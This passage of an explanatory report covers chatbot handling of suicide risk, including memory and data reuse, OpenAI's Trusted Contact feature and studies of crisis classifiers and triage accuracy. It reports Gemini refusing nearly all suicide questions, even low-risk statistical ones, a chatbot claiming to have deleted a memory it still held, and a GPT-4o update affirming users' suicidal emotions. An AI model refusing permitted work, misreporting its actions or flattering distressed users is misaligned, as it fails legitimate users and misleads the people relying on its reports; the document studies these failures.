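A ban on all reuse would go too far. Crisis Text Line's triage also used one person's messages to help another, and few people would want the helpline to answer strictly in order of arrival while someone attempting suicide waited. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, from the research institute Data & Society, proposes a more workable rule for chatbots. It would prohibit the use of people's data for advertising, targeting or model training without consent, and require explicit, revocable consent for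 any other nonessential use.

### Limiting what a chatbot remembers

The Center for Democracy & Technology has focused on memory. In *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized*, Sampson and Bogen (2025) examined the techniques chatbots use to adapt to individuals. Bogen's summary in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* includes storing transcripts, extracting facts about users and building profiles of their preferences and behaviour. Users who want something forgotten may have to delete both the memory and the conversation it came from. In the team's tests, a chatbot sometimes said it had removed a memory but, when pressed, revealed that the memory was still there. A reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and couldn't.

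The centre's Ruchika Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, proposes letting users divide a chatbot's memory by subject. They could, for example, tell it to recall health conversations only when they ask for health advice and never for work. Joshi found that the main assistants at the time offered no reliable way to do this, so a private medical detail could appear in a work email and reveal a disability to an employer.

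Memory can also cause trouble without revealing anything. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), the AI scientist Josh Joseph imagines a user who mentions money worries in passing. Weeks later, the chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs that may suit them less, and they never learn why. A remembered suicidal thought could affect career advice in the same way. The chatbot might recommend undemanding work to someone who recovered months ago. Joshi's proposal would keep the thought out of that conversation.

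But dividing up a memory takes some effort, which a person in crisis is unlikely to make. Even among the disabled adults in the study by Taheri and colleagues, who were experienced with technology, four of the eight who discussed controls on individual messages didn't want them. They preferred broader control over where information could be used, how long it lasted, who could see it and where the chatbot got it. Automatically deleting records of distress after a set time would probably protect more people than a settings page would.

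### The same protections for everyone

A company could avoid many of these problems by giving every user the same strong protections by default. The chatbot would withhold dangerous details from everyone and reply supportively to whatever a user had just written. Helplines would stay in a fixed place on the screen, much like Replika's "Get Help" button. The company wouldn't need to estimate who was suicidal or under 18, so it would have no risk profile to leak and no reason to ask for a selfie from an adult it had mistaken for a minor.

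Blanket refusals fail people who have good reasons to discuss suicide. In October 2024, McBain's team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Gemini refused to answer almost all of them, including which US state had the highest suicide rate, a question that clinicians rated as very low risk. That would have frustrated a student writing an essay, a journalist, a novelist or a parent trying to understand a child's death. A system that considered context could answer the question for a user who had spent an hour comparing public health statistics.

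Gemini has since become more forthcoming, and a uniform rule needn't be that broad. A rule that covered only details someone could use to hurt themselves would still allow discussion of statistics, grief and prevention, as well as most fiction. It would still restrict some toxicologists and crime writers, and exempting them would again require judging whether individual users were safe.

More seriously, a narrow rule can't respond to danger that appears only in context. No company could refuse everyone who asks for help rehoming a dog, and a chatbot that keeps no record of a user's earlier despair can't detect when that request is a warning sign. Uniform defaults therefore work best when the request itself is plainly dangerous.

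### Processing a message and keeping a record of it

Supporters of detection reply that the company's computers already have to process a message for the chatbot to answer it. They argue that ignoring a confession of distress would therefore add no privacy and might result in the user's death.

Privacy advocates can answer that permission to process a message doesn't imply permission to label, store or share it. The conversational model processes "I've been thinking about ending it" to produce a reply. A classifier that labels the message creates new information, a judgment about the writer's state of mind. Storing that judgment makes it available later to the company, a court or a thief, and sharing it gives it to someone the user may not have wanted to tell.

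The distinction is sound, but it doesn't count equally against every kind of detection. A classifier that scores a message, shows a banner and immediately discards the score adds very little to the processing that already happens, because the conversational model also has to recognise distress to reply with care. The privacy case against such banners is therefore weak, but it becomes much stronger once the company keeps the score, links it to an account or tells another person.

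Deleting crisis flags does little for users' privacy if the company keeps the conversations, because anyone who obtains the transcripts can run a classifier over them and recreate the flags in an afternoon. Keeping the conversations for a shorter time would do more, though many people like being able to return to old chats.

On May 13, 2026, Meta went further by launching a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with Meta AI inside hardware designed so that Meta can't read them. Christakis observes that a provider unable to read a conversation can't easily hand it over or lose it in a breach, but also can't step in to prevent harm.

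## The case for letting users choose

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that three of the company's aims conflict: keeping teenagers safe, letting people use ChatGPT as they like, and keeping their conversations private. For teenagers, Altman put safety ahead of the other two. ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide with them, even for creative writing, and OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a teenager having suicidal thoughts.

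Altman gave no such ranking for adults. He said they would have freedom "within very broad bounds of safety", so ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He also wanted conversations with AI to have the same legal protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. But he made an exception for the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life, which OpenAI might pass to human reviewers. If an adult writes that they want to die, his position on freedom, his position on privacy or the exception could apply.

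A month later, while defending a plan to allow erotica for adults, Altman said OpenAI would let users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He also said it would treat users in crisis "very differently" (Storyboard18, 2025, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). The two promises can conflict because the company must first judge who is in crisis, and users may disagree with its judgment.

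One option is to let adults decide, while they are well, what a chatbot should look for, what it should store and whom it should alert.

### Why the decision might belong to the user

Users know things that a company can't infer from their messages, such as whether they write crime fiction, whether a sister would come over to help or panic if alerted, and whether their last hospital stay helped. Adults can generally refuse medical treatment even when doctors think the refusal is unwise, so it would be odd to give them no say over a chatbot's alerts.

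A single threshold also works badly for people with different needs. Someone who has survived two suicide attempts might gladly accept several false alarms a year in return for one phone call at the right moment, while someone who has never been suicidal might find even one false alarm humiliating.

Letting users choose whether to have alerts could also make the alerts more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one user in 1,000 is in crisis, only about 7% of its flags are right. If people at higher risk sign up for alerts and one in 50 of them is in crisis, about 62% of the same classifier's flags are right.

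People might also speak more freely if they knew the rules beforehand. Some avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and a promise to alert only one friend they have named might reassure them. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with chatbots.

### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, puts part of this idea into practice. An adult with a personal account enters another adult's name, email address and, optionally, phone number in the settings. ChatGPT then sends that person an invitation explaining the role. They don't need a ChatGPT account, but they must accept within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else but can't invite the same person again, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

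Nothing more happens unless OpenAI's automated monitoring detects a serious safety concern in something the user writes. ChatGPT then warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message.

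The warning is the most valuable part for a user who cares about consent. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that if a user doesn't receive it, the conversation won't go to human review and the contact won't hear anything. But a user who doesn't want anyone to know may stop typing when the warning appears.

An hour is quick for a human review but may be too long for someone about to act, and OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service. The feature may also cover less than it did at launch. The announcement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the current help page mentions only suicide. If OpenAI changed its practice along with its wording, non-suicidal self-injury no longer leads to a message.

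### What the contact and the reviewers learn

The message to the contact names the user and says that they discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern. It encourages the contact to check in, links to advice and cautions that the system may have misread the conversation. The contact doesn't learn what the user wrote or whether they mentioned a plan.

The reviewers learn much more than the friend, because they read the conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify how much of it they see, or whether they know whose it is. So a stranger may read the whole conversation while the friend gets a few sentences. Some users would prefer that, since they will never meet the reviewer but may see the friend every week. Others would rather show the friend everything and have none of the company's staff read it, but Trusted Contact doesn't offer that option.

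The contact may have to make a serious decision with so little information. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask directly about suicide, which doesn't make suicidal thoughts more likely, and to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. A user who agreed to a phone call from a friend could therefore end up with police at the door, even though OpenAI contacted only the friend. The company recommends that the two people talk beforehand about what kind of check-in would help. The user could then explain why a police visit would frighten them, but the friend could still call emergency services.

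### Objections to unannounced routing

Trusted Contact lets adults choose whom ChatGPT alerts. They have had much less say over which model answers them when they are upset, and many have resented this.

Users resented losing their choice of model even before safety routing began. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warmth, with GPT-5, then brought it back within days after users protested. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that the loss of choice helped turn private disappointment into demands for rights. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that the statistical patterns show associations, not causes.

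The following month, OpenAI began testing a router that could send emotional messages to a stricter model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn this off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One user complained of "silent overrides". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

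At least some users could apparently see a switch after it happened, but they got no reason for it and had no way to prevent it. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes replies labelled as coming from GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

In the statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley justified routing messages to other models by saying that they handle sensitive subjects with extra care. This reasonably explains the routing, but not why OpenAI wouldn't announce each switch. A prominent notice might feel like a diagnosis to someone who had just written about a bereavement, but a small label linking to an explanation would avoid most of that.

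*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a rough picture of what the protesters wanted. Among 27,560 posts that made a specific demand between August 2025 and March 2026, 46% called for accountability, which includes disclosing and explaining changes. About 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as routing and safety restrictions, and 20% wanted more control over which model they used. Many of the posts were about GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, not routing. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its reliability. People who post under a hashtag for saving a model are also not typical users.

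Still, clear labels would address much of the complaint with little loss of safety. A right to refuse the stricter model is harder to defend. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o so agreeable that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, according to The Decoder. Someone in despair may prefer a model because it agrees with them. A preference the same person stated a month earlier, after reading what the stricter model does, would deserve more weight.

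### Who signs up

OpenAI has not published how many people use Trusted Contact, though a spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption." There also seems to be no public count of the messages sent to contacts, or of how many flagged users had a contact.

Uptake will probably be low, because Trusted Contact starts switched off and people tend to stay with whatever setting they start with. This is why employers who enrol staff in a pension automatically get far more savers than those who ask them to apply. Many users may also not know the feature exists. The NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee had never received a notice about it, and neither had several other users she checked with. A colleague who opened a new account in September 2026 wasn't told about it either. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app.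 OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts, but by then the user is already in distress.

The people at greatest risk may be the least likely to enrol. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR she wasn't sure that a chatbot could get people past feeling like a burden. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, would have had to invite someone close to her to be her contact, and the invitation alone might have prompted the questions she was avoiding.

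But some people at high risk do want this feature. Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with members of their peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. Participants asked for a way to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They had already joined a support group, so they were probably more willing than most to involve other people. For users like them, the feature could be very useful even if it never reaches someone like Rottenberg.

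OpenAI could address the problem by asking every adult at sign-up whether they want to name a contact, and letting them decline. It can't switch the feature on for everyone, because users have to choose the contact themselves. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that offering the feature to all users before an emergency would be ideal.

### When the contact is part of the problem

A person might name their husband as a contact and later become afraid of him. If he is the reason for their despair, he would learn from the message that they have been talking about it, and he could use that against them in an argument or a custody case. OpenAI requires the contact to be an adult, but it can't know whether the person is kind. Lockman points out that, unlike a settings page, a trained clinician would help a patient work out whom to choose.

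Removing a trusted contact isn't entirely private either. Users can do it at any time, but OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* explains that the contact then gets a brief notification. This is considerate to a friend who expected to be alerted in a crisis, but it gives someone with a controlling partner a reason to leave the setting alone. Silent removal would fix this, but some friends would then wrongly believe that they would hear if something went wrong.

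Each account can have only one contact, so a user can't ask ChatGPT to try a second person if the first is asleep or has become unsafe.

### Deciding before a crisis

Psychiatry has long used this kind of consent. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well states which treatments they would accept or refuse in a later crisis, and can name someone to make decisions for them. The directive generally takes effect when the person can no longer make treatment decisions.

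Few patients complete a psychiatric advance directive without help. In the 2000s, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities. Depending on the city, between 4% and 13% had a directive, though most of the others said they would want one if they had help. In a later randomised trial, Swanson's team offered some patients a session with a trained helper. About 61% of those patients completed a directive or named a decision-maker, compared with 3% of those who received only written information and referrals. Low uptake of Trusted Contact would therefore be weak evidence that people don't want it. But a sign-up screen offers far less help than a session with a trained helper, so a chatbot company shouldn't expect the same result from it.

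Directives also let people specify more than ChatGPT does. A patient can write that they want their brother called but not their mother, that one drug makes them worse, or that they prefer one hospital to another. A user of Trusted Contact can't tell OpenAI which signs to act on, ask it to wait until morning, or opt out of human review while keeping the alert. No clinician assesses whether the user can still make their own decisions. Many people with suicidal thoughts can, so the alert may go out against the current wishes of someone who is able to decide for themselves.

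What a user wants during a crisis may conflict with what they chose when they signed up, which raises the question of which choice should count. Some advance directives contain a Ulysses clause, which asks clinicians to follow the earlier instructions even if the patient objects. Trusted Contact has no equivalent, so a user in crisis can open the settings and remove the contact. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this stops a message that reviewers are already considering.

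OpenAI could offer users a delay, so that removing a contact took effect only after a day or two. This would protect people from a decision they might regret, and users who asked for it in advance could hardly call it paternalistic. But it would also stop a frightened person from immediately removing a contact they had just realised was dangerous, and the company would have no reliable way to tell the two situations apart.

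## How accurately classifiers find people at risk

Some of the most detailed public figures on this question come from Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing how any software had scored them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six conversations, or 1%. The researchers' language-model judge flagged all six, plus five of the other 594, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. Its positive predictive value was 54.5%, because six of its 11 flags were correct.

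Where real cases are rarer, a much larger share of the same judge's flags would be false alarms. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that such cases made up 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The table applies the judge's accuracy to 100,000 items at each rate.

| Share of items that are real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
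| 1% (Ash conversations) | 1,000 | 833 | 54.5% |
| 0.15% (ChatGPT users in a week) | 150 | 840 | 15% |
| 0.05% (ChatGPT messages) | 50 | 841 | 6% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, while the number of real cases falls sharply. At 0.15%, the judge would raise between five and six false alarms for every person it correctly identified.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for ChatGPT. The three rates are based on different units (conversations, users and messages) and different definitions of a real case. Five false alarms are also too few to measure specificity precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 98.1% to 99.7%, so at a base rate of 0.15% the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 7% to 33%. The judge might do better on ChatGPT, where many harmless conversations are about things like recipes and code. People use Ash to talk about their mental health, so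 its harmless conversations are probably easier to mistake for a crisis.

At a base rate of 0.15%, a classifier that caught every real case would need a specificity of 99.85% for even half its flags to be right. That means it could wrongly flag only about one in 670 harmless cases.

### What the Ash audit found

Stamatis and colleagues used the judge to look for failures in the two systems that directly protect Ash's users, the conversational model and a separate classifier. The classifier reads users' messages in two stages. A fast model flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then filters out false alarms. If the slower model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

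The researchers ran the judge four times on each of 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

In September, a flag in any one of the four runs was enough. The judge flagged 576 conversations, 300 of which the classifier had already caught. The psychologists read the other 276 and confirmed 45 real cases (16%). They couldn't keep up with that much reading, so in December the researchers required flags in at least three runs. That left 68 conversations to read, and 35 of them (51%) were real cases. The stricter rule would have excluded 318 of the conversations flagged in September, but it seems little would have been lost, because the psychologists had found no conversation among those 318 in which a user at risk got no crisis resources.

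Over the two months, the psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the conversational model had given the user crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end of the conversation. In another, the model got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't provide a hotline. In the third, it talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning a crisis service, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. Counting the third case as a failure is strict, but it keeps the measure simple.

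The audit doesn't establish the classifier's sensitivity, because nobody checked whether the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged were real cases. If they all were, the classifier caught 85% of the real cases among the conversations the judge flagged, but its true sensitivity could be much lower. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations were real cases, as in the random sample, there would be about 200, and 80 misses would put the sensitivity at around 60%. That estimate is weak because it rests on only six cases. But even at 85%, a product that relied on the classifier alone would have left a lot of people without help.

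A second system helps because it can catch messages the classifier misses. One user had explained to Ash a private code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and different levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages because they no longer mentioned self-harm or suicide explicitly. The conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

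The random sample of 600 is the best check on cases that every automated system missed, because the clinicians did not use flags to choose those conversations. All six users at risk had received crisis resources, but six cases are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, and a judge that caught only 54% of real cases would still catch all six about one time in 40.

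In their audit, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash fails to offer needed crisis resources in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. They use the rule of thumb that if a sample contains no failures, the true rate is probably below three divided by the sample size. But only about 1% of the conversations called for crisis resources, so a failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean failing in about half the conversations that needed them.

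Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has had research funding from it. The conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research, who may differ from other users. Both are good reasons to want an outside audit. But the company's staff reported each of the three failures individually and had clinicians check a random sample, and there seems to be no comparable public audit of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

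### The banner in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it with invented cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine that February, describes seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts. They ranged from a person who wished they wouldn't wake up to people who had a method in mind. The team wrote each scenario with and without medical findings such as blood test results, then submitted each of the 14 resulting vignettes 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex.

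ChatGPT's "Help is available" banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared for just one of the six vignettes that described someone with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind.

The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts only weakly support this. The banner appeared for one of the six vignettes with a method and three of the eight without one. If the four banners had been assigned at random, the six vignettes with a method would have received one or none about 40% of the time. The press release also refers to people describing "specific plans", but these six vignettes mention a method the person has thought about, which is less than a plan.

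There is much stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought about a particular method and wanted help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the message and changed nothing else about the patient, it appeared in none. Those test results have no bearing on whether someone needs a helpline. People may well paste test results into a health chatbot, so this failure could easily occur in ordinary use.

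The written replies did better. With or without the test results, ChatGPT Health advised the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians who set the standard considered acceptable. As with Ash, the model that wrote the replies detected a risk that did not trigger the automatic notice.

The paper's headline result, which doesn't concern the banner, is that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this result in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original prompts made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't allow it to ask questions. They gave the same four emergency vignettes to six other models, which underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompts, 50% when they answered patient-style messages in their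 own words, and 21% when they had to answer those same messages with a single letter.

They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the banner result. But their finding gives some reason for caution, because if a blood test result could switch the banner off, the exam-like format of the prompts might also have affected whether it appeared.

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a fix for the banner, and nobody seems to have published a retest. The results are from three days in January 2026, so the banner may behave differently now.

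### When clinicians disagree

All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with clinicians' judgment, but clinicians often disagree with each other. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians read short psychiatric cases and chose one of four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. Two clinicians who read the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

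The study also tested 15 chatbots by giving them all the relevant facts of each case in a single message, typically more than 500 words long, and having them pick a level of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low (5.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but pointed to the absence of active suicidal intent or another classic sign of an emergency.

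Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. When a person needed to see someone within a week, the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only about 20% of the time. So models like these can recognise most emergencies when given the facts, but they are poor at telling an emergency from something that can wait a few days. A real user is unlikely to supply a complete history, and Weilnhammer and colleagues say future tests should make the chatbot ask for it.

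VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, checks how well a chatbot handles suicide risk. One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model grades the conversation. The grades cover whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

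*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared automated grades with clinicians' grades for 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians graded each conversation, and their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77. The main grading model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other.

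Automated grading is good enough to compare chatbots or to check whether an update has made one worse, but not to certify that a chatbot is safe. Across four grading models, the automated grades caught between 77% and 85% of the replies that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. A chatbot could therefore score well while a fair number of its dangerous replies went unnoticed. When the clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was one giving the best grade and another the worst.

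The results also show how often the chatbots neglected to ask. In half of the conversations, according to the main grading model, the chatbot failed to establish whether a user who might be at risk was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. (OpenAI has since replaced both of its models in the test.)

The test has a weakness in the cases where detection is hardest, when users only hint at suicidal thoughts. The researchers told the simulated users how openly to talk about these thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 37% of the time. A simulated user who was supposed to drop hints might have spoken plainly, or the reverse. None of the simulated users was under 18. All of the researchers work for Spring Health and hold shares in it. VERA-MH grades replies to simulated users, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how many real users in crisis a chatbot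 misses.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Most classifiers must classify every message, however ambiguous. Software could instead decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person. This works only if the software can identify the unclear cases, and a chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help with that. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots expressed high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 emergencies they rated too low.

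Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, instead measure how consistently a language model labels the same text. Their system runs the model repeatedly, and each time the model labels the text safe, unsafe or in need of escalation. After each round, the system calculates a margin of error for how often each label comes up and drops any label that is clearly behind the leader. The last label left is the decision. If the system reaches its limit on calls before then, it passes the text to a second model with a different role, then to a third, and finally to a clinician. The three roles imitate a front-line screener, a clinical supervisor and a compliance officer.

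The system needs more calls when the model's two most common labels are close in frequency. If Δ is the gap between their frequencies and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong label, it needs about 2 ln(2/δ)/Δ² calls per label. Suppose the model answers "unsafe" 70% of the time and "safe" 20% of the time, and δ is 5%. The gap is 0.5, so the system needs about 30 calls per label, or 90 for all three labels. Halving the gap quadruples the number of calls. A plain statement of suicidal intent should therefore take few calls to classify, while an ambiguous one soon uses up the allowed calls and is escalated.

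The method guarantees only that, with high probability, it will either find the label the model would give most often or escalate. It can't check whether that label is correct. If a model consistently mislabels a certain kind of message, it will give the same wrong label 30 times in a row, and the system will treat that agreement as certainty.

The results fit this limitation. On 161 examples from a collection of chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, a single call to one model wrongly flagged 15.9% of the safe examples, while the full system wrongly flagged 9.5%. Karnam and Joshi describe this as a 40% reduction, but it is a drop from roughly seven mistakes to four, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. A version that used much less computation, calling each model in the chain once, wrongly flagged 11.4%. On 250 Reddit posts, the full system lowered the rate only from 23.7%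 to 22.7%.

The full system missed 28.3% of the unsafe examples, the same share as a single call. Some of these apparent misses were probably labelling errors, since a few of the examples marked unsafe were appropriate refusals by a chatbot. The system also missed the same five of 50 posts from a suicide forum on Reddit, however many calls it made. Two of the writers explicitly denied being suicidal, one was asking how to help someone else, and two expressed their distress only indirectly.

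These error rates exclude the examples sent to a clinician, but those were only about 4% of the first collection and 1% of the Reddit examples. If a company applied the system to every ChatGPT conversation, even 1% would be far too many for people to read, and 80 or 90 calls per message would be far too many to run. The design makes more sense as a second stage, for messages already flagged by a classifier that uses less computing power. Like human review, it might then remove some obvious false alarms, but it couldn't recover cases the first classifier missed.

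### Predicting attempts

The algorithms for predicting suicide and self-harm that Spittal and colleagues reviewed were much less informative than Ash's judge. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, measures how much a flag multiplies the odds that a case is real. It was about 119 for Ash's judge, though with only six real cases it could plausibly be as low as 30. It was about 10 for algorithms that predicted suicide.

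Those algorithms also classed most of the people they were meant to find as low risk. In studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, they identified 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 46% of those who later went to hospital for self-harm. In studies that compared patients known to have harmed themselves with selected others, they identified 82% of the self-harm cases, but this design tends to exaggerate accuracy, which helps explain why some algorithms look so impressive. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

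Risk doesn't seem to be easier to predict in teenagers. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, another meta-analysis, reports a combined sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96% for non-suicidal self-injury.

Prediction gets harder as the time window gets shorter, because fewer people come to harm within it. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, about 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. An algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what Spittal and colleagues observed for suicide, would be correct for about 58% of the people it flagged over the year, but only 30% over the four weeks. A company deciding whether to send the police needs to predict what will happen in the next few hours, an even shorter window.

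Chat messages might be better evidence than the health records most of these algorithms used, because people sometimes tell a chatbot what they are thinking in the middle of the night, when no clinician is there to record it. To test this, researchers would have to link conversations to later deaths and hospital visits, which none of the chatbot studies above does. Until they do, a company has little basis for claiming it can tell which of its suicidal users are about to act.

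### Errors across languages and groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A classifier trained mainly on how one group talks about distress may miss people who describe it differently, or flag them for ordinary figures of speech. The coded messages in the Ash audit and the indirect Reddit posts show that these systems can miss unusual or indirect wording. Such errors plausibly affect speakers of other languages and dialects more often, but none of these studies measures this. Mount Sinai's researchers say they plan to test health chatbots in languages other than English.

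The little evidence on race and sex is mildly encouraging. Each ChatGPT Health vignette had 16 versions, split evenly between Black and white patients and between male and female patients. The banner appeared in no version of ten vignettes and in every version of at least one, so neither race nor sex made any difference in at least 11 of the 14. But the prompts only stated the patient's race and didn't vary how the patient wrote, which is where one would expect a text classifier to make mistakes.

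One study that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had a more worrying result. Its algorithm used the records of an American Indian health service in the southwestern United States to predict self-harm within 90 days. It identified 37% of the patients who went on to harm themselves and wrongly flagged 28% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 2.5% harmed themselves, compared with 1.9% of all patients, so flagged patients were only slightly more likely to harm themselves than the average patient. Most of the other algorithms in the review did considerably better, but this one was also built with different data and a different method, so the comparison can't show that the patients' background was the reason. Still, a company can't assume that an accuracy figure from one population will hold in another.

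Measuring such differences would take a lot of data. To estimate a classifier's sensitivity for one group of users to within ten percentage points, a company would need around 60 confirmed cases from that group if the true figure was about 80%. Clinicians would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen conversations to find them at Ash's base rate of 1%, or about 40,000 at a rate of 0.15%. Reading only flagged conversations would be quicker, but it would leave out the people the classifier missed. The company would also need to know which users belonged to the group, and many people have never told a chatbot their ethnicity or first language.

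## Whether more context makes replies safer

Classifiers miss people in distress partly because they process too little of the conversation, which is one argument for giving chatbots more information about their users. Researchers can test whether this helps by asking a model the same question with and without the user's background and comparing the replies. In these tests, background usually helps, and a few facts seem to provide most of the benefit. But long conversations and stored memories can make replies worse.

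### The same question with and without background

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called PENGUIN to make this comparison. It contains 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, including health, relationships and money. Each scenario pairs a question with up to ten facts about the person asking it, such as their age, job and emotional state. Some scenarios come from Reddit posts, and GPT-4o generated the others.

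Six models answered the questions with and without the profile. GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it recognised risk, how much empathy it showed and how well it suited the user. GPT-4o always saw the profile, even when the model that wrote the reply had not. The average score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. On a sample of 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores closely matched those of human raters.

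In one scenario, a 22-year-old student with depression, a history of self-harm and a recent breakup asks whether the chatbot believes in an afterlife. Without a profile giving this background, the model gave a neutral account of religious and scientific views, which scored 1.67. With the profile, it responded to her pain and urged her to talk to someone she trusted, and the score rose to 4.00.

The size of the gain partly reflects how the researchers built the test. One of the three scores measures how well the reply suits the user, and a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly do well on it. For the generated scenarios, the researchers also asked GPT-4o for questions that would look neutral alone but worrying alongside the profile. GPT-4o may also score a reply higher just for mentioning the profile. When a depressed widower with gambling debts asked about finding new hobbies,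 one reply discussed what "the user" needed instead of addressing him, yet it scored 4.33. Still, all six models also got better at recognising risk, so the gain isn't only a product of the scoring.

The benchmark concentrates on high-stakes situations, so it reveals little about whether background makes a model too cautious with people who are fine.

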